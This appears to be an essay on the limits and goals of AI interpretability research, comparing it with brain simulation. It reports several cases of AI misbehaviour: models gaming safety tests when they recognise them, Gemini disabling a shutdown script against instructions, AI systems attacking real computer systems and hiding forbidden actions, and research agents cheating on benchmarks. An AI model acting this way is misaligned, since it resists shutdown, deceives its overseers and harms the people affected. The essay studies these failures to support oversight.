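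Vilas and colleagues call for severe tests, which a proposed algorithm would probably fail if it were wrong. Researchers could, for example, try a method on an untrained network or on a system whose design they already know. Jonas and Kording recommended something similar after their microprocessor study, and such tests are easier to run on AI models because engineers can build networks with a known mechanism.

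He and colleagues apply Marr's three levels to deception. At the top level, researchers would define what counts as deception, then vary the prompts and the training to learn when it happens. At the middle level, they would check whether the model's activity differs between honest and deceptive answers, and whether all the deceptive answers come from one algorithm or several. At the bottom level, they would look for the circuits that track the truth and the user's beliefs.

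This is a sensible order of work, but the first step could go wrong in the way Buzsáki described. "Deception", like "attention", is an everyday word for something people do, and a model may have no single mechanism that matches it. If several unrelated algorithms produce deceptive answers, a detector built for one will miss the others. He and colleagues also warn against assuming that a model uses all the information researchers can find in it. In mice, scientists can read what the animal sees or does from neurons all over the brain, but those neurons do not always affect its behaviour. AI researchers can at least check this by changing the model's activity and watching its output.

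### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

A computer could in principle search for explanations automatically, and complete access ought to make the search easy. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, proved that it does not. They studied a basic task, which is to find the smallest part of a network that gives the same output as the whole. For a network *M* and a part *C*, the local version of the task concerns a single input *x*, and the global version concerns all possible inputs:

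local: find the smallest C such that C(x) = M(x)

global: find the smallest C such that C(x) = M(x) for every x

The obvious method, trying every subset of neurons, is impractical because even a network with 302 neurons, as many as the worm has, contains 2³⁰² subsets, or about 8 × 10⁹⁰. Adolfi and colleagues showed that both versions of the task are NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Under similar assumptions, no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

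The proofs assume that the researcher can read and change every neuron, so the difficulty they identify remains even with all the advantages Millidge describes. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had reached a similar conclusion about cognitive systems in general, so AI models and brains are alike on this point.

A small example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how a search can mislead. Their toy network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the parts are on and 0 otherwise:

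| Part | When it is on |
|---|---|
| v₁ | when x₂ is 1 |
| v₂ and v₃ | when x₁ is 1 |
| v₄ and v₅ | when x₁ and x₂ differ |
| v₆ | never |

The parts v₂ and v₃ always cancel each other, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network outputs x₂. The smallest circuit that does this is v₁ alone. Suppose a researcher tries removing one part at a time and discards it if the output does not change. Only v₆ can go, because removing any of the other five changes the output, so the search stops with five parts instead of one. Four of those five respond to x₁, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the output depends on x₁.

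Another circuit, made of v₂ and v₄, also outputs x₂ and has no part in common with v₁. Full access to the network does not remove this form of underdetermination, because a researcher who can see everything still has two correct circuits. Brain modellers could not tell which parameters were right, whereas AI researchers know the parameters but may not be able to tell which description of them is best. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits, since different methods of analysis can yield different circuits for the same behaviour of a language model.

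The hardness results have limits, many of them acknowledged in the papers. They concern the worst case, and people often solve NP-hard problems in practice because the cases they meet are easier. Trained networks might have a structure that makes them easier to explain, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. An explanation can also be useful without being the shortest possible.

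*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) shows that a computer can quickly solve an easier problem, finding a circuit that reproduces the output for one input and contains at least one neuron it cannot work without. The circuit may also include many unnecessary neurons. The paper argues that popular automated methods mostly find such circuits, which would explain why their results are often interesting and why different methods disagree. Finding the smallest circuit that works for all inputs appears to be even harder than finding the smallest one for a single input. This partly explains why a circuit can match a model on every example in a study and then fail on new ones.

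Hadad and colleagues have made some progress on that failure. They use software that can prove facts about a network for a whole range of inputs at once. Their circuits for image-recognition networks come with this guarantee:

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ, for every z within distance ε of a chosen image

Here f_G(z) is the output of the whole network for an image *z*, f_C(z) is the output of the circuit, and δ is the largest difference the researchers will accept. To prove that the difference stays within δ, they feed the same image to the network and the circuit, and the software searches for any image in the range on which the two differ by more than δ. Circuits from standard methods often failed this test after tiny changes to the image. In one version of their search, the number of checks grows with the square of the number of parts, to roughly 91,000 for 302 parts, and each check can be slow.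 The guarantee covers only inputs very close to the chosen images, and the researchers tested standard vision models rather than large language models.

### Can a short explanation describe a huge model?

Even if a computer found every circuit in a model, people would still have to understand them. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that this may be impossible. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, about a billion times the size of a one-paragraph explanation. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

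Because a summary has to leave things out, Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to omit the rare cases that follow no simple rule. Those cases are often the dangerous ones. The attribution graphs described in the previous section have the same weakness, since they could not show how Claude recognised a request for malware when the request's spelling was scrambled.

They also think the results so far have been poor. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performs a single task. The team found a group of components that seemed to perform the task, but those components explained the model's answers less well when the team slightly changed the format of the questions.

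This argument is strong against a short explanation of everything a model does, but much weaker against a long one that people consult one part at a time. No engineer can remember all the code in a large operating system, yet engineers find and repair faults in it because the code is divided into modules and each module has a description. It is uncertain whether AI models can be divided up this way. AI agents have started to write the descriptions, as in the 2026 study of Qwen's neurons, so the months of human labour that analysing Chinchilla required may become less of an obstacle.

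In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". That was too harsh even then, because Anthropic had published its circuit tracing work two months earlier. That August, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that success stories were increasing quickly, although many people still dismissed the field. But *Understanding Large Language Models*, from July 2026, concludes that current methods usually explain only a narrow subset of a model's abilities, prompts or neurons.

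As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which works top-down from a concept such as honesty. They point out that deleting whole layers of a model often changes its behaviour little, which suggests that single components reveal little. They report using the method to make models more honest and harder to attack. Engineers can make these changes without knowing how the model works, just as Jirsa's team could simulate an epilepsy patient's seizures without modelling single neurons.

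The method's drawback is that somebody has to choose the concept first. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* similarly argues that, when looking for circuits, researchers who search for an algorithm they specified in advance cannot discover one that nobody thought of. Top-down search therefore suits known dangers, but to find unknown ones, researchers also need a way to notice what they were not looking for. This need is the best remaining argument for the bottom-up approach.

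### Where AI models may be harder than brains

Some differences between brains and AI models make the models harder to study. Neuroscientists still use the map of the worm's nervous system that White's group published in 1986, because the worm has hardly changed. AI developers replace their models every few months, and two networks can learn different algorithms for the same task, so a detailed account of one model may be out of date before anyone finishes it. Some circuits, such as induction heads, recur from model to model, but a project that took years would depend on most circuits doing so.

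He and colleagues suggest that functions may also be harder to locate in artificial networks than in brains. The brain's learning rules may mostly adjust each connection using signals from nearby, which would lead neighbouring cells to specialise. The usual training algorithm for AI adjusts every weight to reduce one overall error, so a function can end up spread across many layers. When a researcher disables one component of a model, others may compensate, making that component look less important than it was. Brains also compensate for damage, so experience with brain injuries may be useful here.

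Unlike a slice of rat cortex, an AI model might also behave differently because people are studying it. Park worried that a capable model could learn how interpretability tools work and use that knowledge to give researchers false confidence. He wanted researchers to keep their plans off the internet and out of training data, and to stop models from examining their own internals. Many safety researchers opposed the first measure.

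Millidge considered this kind of deception difficult because the model probably would not know which tools people were using. Researchers can also examine the weights before they run the model, when it cannot react. This addresses the problem well for methods that use only the weights. But sparse autoencoders, probes and attribution graphs depend on activity recorded while the model processes text, and a model that recognised the text as a test could process it differently. Keeping the tools secret might reduce this risk, but it would also prevent outside researchers from checking whether the tools work.

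## How interpretability research sets its goals, 2023–2026

Even with full access to a model, each research team has to set a goal by deciding what to look for inside the model and how much it must understand before calling the model safe. Two of the leading teams changed their goals between 2023 and 2026. They announced the change and gave their reasons, which the leaders of the Human Brain Project mostly did not do.

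### Anthropic's target for 2027

Anthropic's interpretability team initially set aspirations without deadlines. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described the team's research as a foundation for later work. The team's immediate task was to deal with superposition.

The team also tried to explain networks far simpler than a language model, which had 16 to 64 neurons per layer and recognised handwritten digits. In the January 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, they reported finding features that looked meaningful, such as several for slightly different ways of drawing the same digit. But they saw no clear sign that the network really used these features, which might only have been clusters of similar pictures. The problem was harder than they expected, and they switched to language models.

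Brain simulators moved on to mammals before anyone could emulate a worm. Anthropic's interpretability team also skipped the smaller system, but this did less harm than in brain simulation because sparse autoencoders went on to find interpretable features in language models. The team acknowledged that its newer work still left doubt about whether these were the model's "true features".

Anthropic's best-known target dates from April 2025, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the long-term aim to a medical scan. Developers would examine a model for tendencies such as lying or seeking power, train it further to correct any they found, and scan it again.

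In the same essay, Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 goal is consistent with that timeline only if it is much weaker than the full scan. It's hard to say how much weaker, because he did not specify which problems count, what share of them would be "most", or how often a tool could be wrong and still count as reliable.

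Amodei also based the date mainly on his forecast for AI, rather than on the pace of interpretability research. He expected that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he wanted the interpretability tools to be ready in time. He acknowledged that they had far to go. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

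Anthropic does not appear to have publicly confirmed or withdrawn the target since then. The best evidence of progress towards it comes from audits, in which researchers look for hidden problems in a model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that translates a model's activity into English. One copy of the model describes the activity *h* in words, and another tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone:

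h → description → ĥ

Training rewards the two copies for making ĥ close to *h*, so a description that leaves out important information does badly. But training doesn't directly require the description to be true, or even readable.

Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The team checked these findings with other methods. On a separate benchmark, where AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those using the baseline methods.

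These results are useful, but they can't show that researchers can detect most of a model's problems. That would require knowing how many problems the model has, which researchers know only when they have planted the problems themselves. A tool might find nine out of ten planted problems and still miss the kind that arises by accident.

### Google DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. They gave two main reasons. Progress towards that goal had disappointed them, both in their own work and in other people's. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, that of large models reasoning at length and acting in complicated environments.

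They also thought they had fooled themselves about their progress. For much of 2024 they had tried to improve sparse autoencoders by reducing the error in reconstructing a model's activity. The error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be for an autoencoder to be useful for safety. They learned much more by trying autoencoders on particular tasks, where simpler tools often did better.

Their remedy is the proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for a larger goal. A team first chooses the larger goal, such as catching a model that is secretly working against its developers. It then looks for a task researchers can attempt on today's models, such as finding a goal that colleagues have trained a model to hide. The task is worth doing only if success would convince the team that it was closer to the larger goal.

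The team's main example comes from Anthropic, and Nanda also opened a talk with it, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with steering, which changes a model's activity while it runs:

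h′ = h − αv

Here *h* is the original activity, *v* is a direction that represents the idea "this is a test", and α sets the strength of the change. Researchers commonly find such a direction by subtracting the model's average activity on ordinary prompts from its average activity on prompts about tests. Suppose these averages are (1, 1) and (3, 1), so *v* is (2, 0). With α at 1, an activity of (3, 2) becomes (1, 2), so the first number, which signals a test, falls to its ordinary level and the second number stays the same.

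When researchers used steering to reduce Claude's awareness of being tested, it misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases, compared with 0% without steering. The 8% figure doesn't measure how Claude behaves in normal use, because steering only partly removed that awareness and may have disturbed other things too. But it does show that the 0% was misleading, and the researchers learned this without understanding most of the model. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the simple steering direction.

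Nanda, Smith and colleagues let researchers explore a question out of curiosity, without starting from a proxy task, but expect them to set a time limit beforehand and then use what they found to do something measurable. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. Researchers who want to continue without a proxy task may set one more limited period, but the team advises against a third.

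The team also tries the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied every time, so they did not need to examine its internal activity.

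One commenter on the announcement objected to this approach, arguing that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and that Newton or Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories. The team accepts that some researchers should work this way, but says its members disagree about how many. It expects too many researchers to choose curiosity-driven work anyway, because they enjoy it.

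### Leo Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied in *an ambitious vision for interpretability* that the more ambitious goal is still worth pursuing. He was giving his own opinion rather than his team's. He compared the pragmatic approach to fixing software by changing settings until it works, without learning why the fix worked, and so without being able to tell when it will fail. A debugger, which shows what a program is doing at each step, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

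The DeepMind team warns that proxy tasks can also mislead. Suppose a test for a lie detector contains 90 lies that the model admits in its written reasoning and ten that it conceals. A detector that only searches for admissions scores 90% but catches none of the concealed lies, which matter most. A commenter on Gao's post warned that if developers use a detector to decide which models to keep, or train models against it, they favour models whose faults it misses.

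Gao doesn't object to measurement, and proposes tests of his own. One of them, causal scrubbing, checks whether a proposed circuit accounts for a behaviour. Researchers replace the activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant with activity from other inputs. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

He sees clear progress by a weaker version of this test. In 2022 researchers described a circuit for a simple language task that included more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team's sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check such a circuit, the team replaces every unit outside it with that unit's average over all kinds of text, which is stricter than using the average over examples of the task. The comparison somewhat favours the new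 method, as he acknowledges, because his team trained new models to be simple, whereas the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model.

Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures Gao knows. He takes this as a sign that the field still has room to improve, and notes that it creates a bad incentive, because researchers who adopt a stricter test may work harder for a result that looks no more impressive than the last one. He suggests explaining small models first, since a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

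That order of work is more cautious than the Human Brain Project's, but it may take too long. A supporter of ambitious interpretability commented on the post that a research plan should count as promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Advanced AI may arrive sooner than that. The two camps are closer on method than their names suggest, since Gao wants hard tests and the DeepMind team welcomes any complicated technique that wins on a proxy task. They disagree mainly about whether a partial explanation will still work on later models.

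### Anthropic's new priorities

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had long aimed to understand models fully, but it now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training, but often at a higher level than single components.

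Much of the change came from recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic wanted to know what had driven these decisions and to explain them to the public. Investigating a known incident is a much narrower job than auditing a system to discover whether anything is wrong.

For researchers who follow the advice to try simple methods first, the easiest way to find out what a model is thinking is to read its written reasoning, as the DeepMind team did with Gemini. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models put less of their thinking into words, researchers will need tools that read the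 internal activity directly. Anthropic's team is now working on such tools, which could also help with the 2027 target.

### Comparison with the Human Brain Project

The table compares how the two efforts chose and checked their goals.

| | Human Brain Project | Interpretability research at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | ten years, set by the funding contest | 2027 for Anthropic's detection target, and two-week checks at DeepMind |
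| Control | three executives until 2015, then a larger board | each company's own leaders |
| Independent review | panels chosen by the European Commission, and a mediation committee | no outside body with power over the plans, though rivals test published methods |
| Intermediate tests | numbers of users and contributions, but no agreed test of a simulated brain | hidden goals, other proxy tasks and tests of explanations |
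| Stopping a line of work | difficult once more than a hundred institutions depended on the plan | quick, as when DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders |

Amodei's target has the same weakness as the promise of a simulated brain, because nobody agreed beforehand on how to tell whether it had been met. Anthropic has written better targets. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of safety goals that the company has since completed or substantially changed. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's reward programme combined, and Anthropic said it was moderately confident of success.

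Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with reward programmes it had run on its biological-weapons safeguards. Anthropic judged the result itself, but readers can compare the outcome with the original promise, which was difficult to do with Blue Brain's claim of "mission accomplished".

Competition has partly made up for the lack of outside reviewers. For example, DeepMind's team tested the sparse autoencoders that Anthropic had done much to popularise. Neither team needed the other's permission, and DeepMind could change course without the resignations and threatened boycott that preceded the flagship's reforms. Competing teams may still all choose the same approach. Two of the most prominent teams moved away from full reverse-engineering at about the same time, leaving fewer people to find out whether it could have worked.

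The field is also smaller than the Human Brain Project, which involved more than 500 researchers. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on the subject full time. Each team is therefore easier to redirect. The gap in spending may be smaller than the gap in headcount, because AI companies pay high salaries and their experiments can need a lot of computing power.

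A company's owners can fund research that no public agency would support, and can end it just as easily. They also have commercial reasons for their choices. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage over competitors, especially where customers need explanations of a model's decisions. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying or working with the interpretability company Goodfire, and Altman took a particular interest in Nick Cammarata's work there. One executive's enthusiasm could direct a lot of money to research that assumes neurons are readable, before other researchers have settled whether they are. European neuroscientists could threaten to boycott the Human Brain Project, but outside researchers have much less influence over a company.

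### Could AI agents do the work?

One objection to bottom-up research is that it takes too many people too long. AI agents that do research could change this, and their first results on problems with a clear score are impressive. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine agents worked for a combined 800 hours on a training problem. For about $18,000, they closed 97% of the performance gap between a starting method and a model trained on correct answers.

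Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried ten problems, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models. For each benchmark *b*, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

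closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If a model scores 0.4, a method raises its score to 0.7, and the best possible score is 1, the method has closed half the gap. The team combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* results together and takes the *n*th root. Results of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring one benchmark.

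The best methods reduced all ten problems and worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training hardware, while the researchers received $150.

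Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest. The humans could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them. The team also caught and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including agents that secretly used benchmark data.

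In one respect these results weaken the case for bottom-up work. The agents fixed the models' behaviour through training, without anyone having to explain how the models worked inside. If such fixes need few resources and carry over to larger models, slow reverse-engineering work has to offer something they can't. Gao would answer that nobody knows when the fixes will stop working. The agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones they were developed on, which is encouraging, but the gap between those models and much more advanced AI is far larger.

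Agents could also greatly reduce the work of reverse-engineering, as they did when they wrote descriptions of Qwen's neurons. Researchers can check such descriptions automatically, which gives agents a score to improve, much like the benchmarks in Chen's study. Gao's strictest tests are less suitable for now, because if two explanations both score zero, an agent can't tell which is better. Agents would have to work on the weaker tests, and might become very good at passing them without explaining the model. Chen and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they gave agents only one benchmark to improve and the gains did not carry over to others.

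People also have to read the results of automated research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which reports three cases from the research organisation Arcadia Impact, found that a single run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, described in dense jargon. Researchers who looked through them often misunderstood what had happened. This problem is far more serious when the goal is for people to understand a model than when it is a better benchmark score, because people can't learn how a model works from an explanation they can't follow.

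The risk is greatest if developers rely on agents to argue that a new model is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a plan in which agents assemble the safety evidence for each new generation of AI and gradually take over the research. It warns that this evidence could be catastrophically misleading even if no agent intends sabotage, because people may miss the agents' mistakes on questions that are hard to check. One such question is whether an explanation covers every dangerous behaviour of a model.
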